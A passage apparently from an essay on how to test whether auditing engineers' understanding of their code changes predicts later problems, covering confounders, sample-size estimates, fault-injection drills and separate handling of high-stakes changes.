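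The changes that engineers fail to explain will often be the harder ones, which would cause more trouble whoever was responsible. The analysis should therefore compare changes of similar size, age and risk. Tran and colleagues also account for the team or author and whether the code is new. If the audit tests each engineer on only one change, no engineer will have both a pass and a failure to compare, so the developer should record each engineer's experience and workload.

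The company's response to the audit could hide the effect. If it has someone study or withdraw each change that fails the audit, those changes will cause less trouble than they otherwise would have. To prevent this, the assessors could keep the individual results for ordinary changes sealed for six months. They couldn't responsibly do this for high-stakes changes, so those need a separate analysis.

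The study would have to be large. Suppose three quarters of changes pass, and problems follow from 5 per cent of the passed changes and 10 per cent of the failed ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, the study would need about 1,080 audited changes, or more than five quarterly audits of 200. Scoring errors make the difference harder to detect. Suppose instead that problems follow from 5 per cent of the changes engineers understand and 10 per cent of those they don't. If the assessors make as many mistakes as in the earlier example, the rates for passed and failed changes become 5.8 and 8.6 per cent. The study would then need about 3,400 changes, so several developers might have to pool their results.

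Drills would give an answer sooner. For each audited change, the developer could introduce a related fault into a copy of the system and time how long the responsible engineer takes to find the cause. With 150 engineers who passed and 50 who failed, a single audit could detect a difference of just under half a standard deviation. To separate the effect of understanding from that of general ability, the developer could randomly choose 25 of the 50 who failed, let them study their changes until they pass, and then run the drill with all 50. With only 25 engineers in each group, the drill could detect only a large effect, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

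If failed changes caused no more trouble than passed ones in a large enough study, a developer would have good reason to stop auditing ordinary changes. That result wouldn't justify dropping audits of high-stakes changes, because a sample of 1,080 would include only about one change as dangerous as the 12 in the earlier example.
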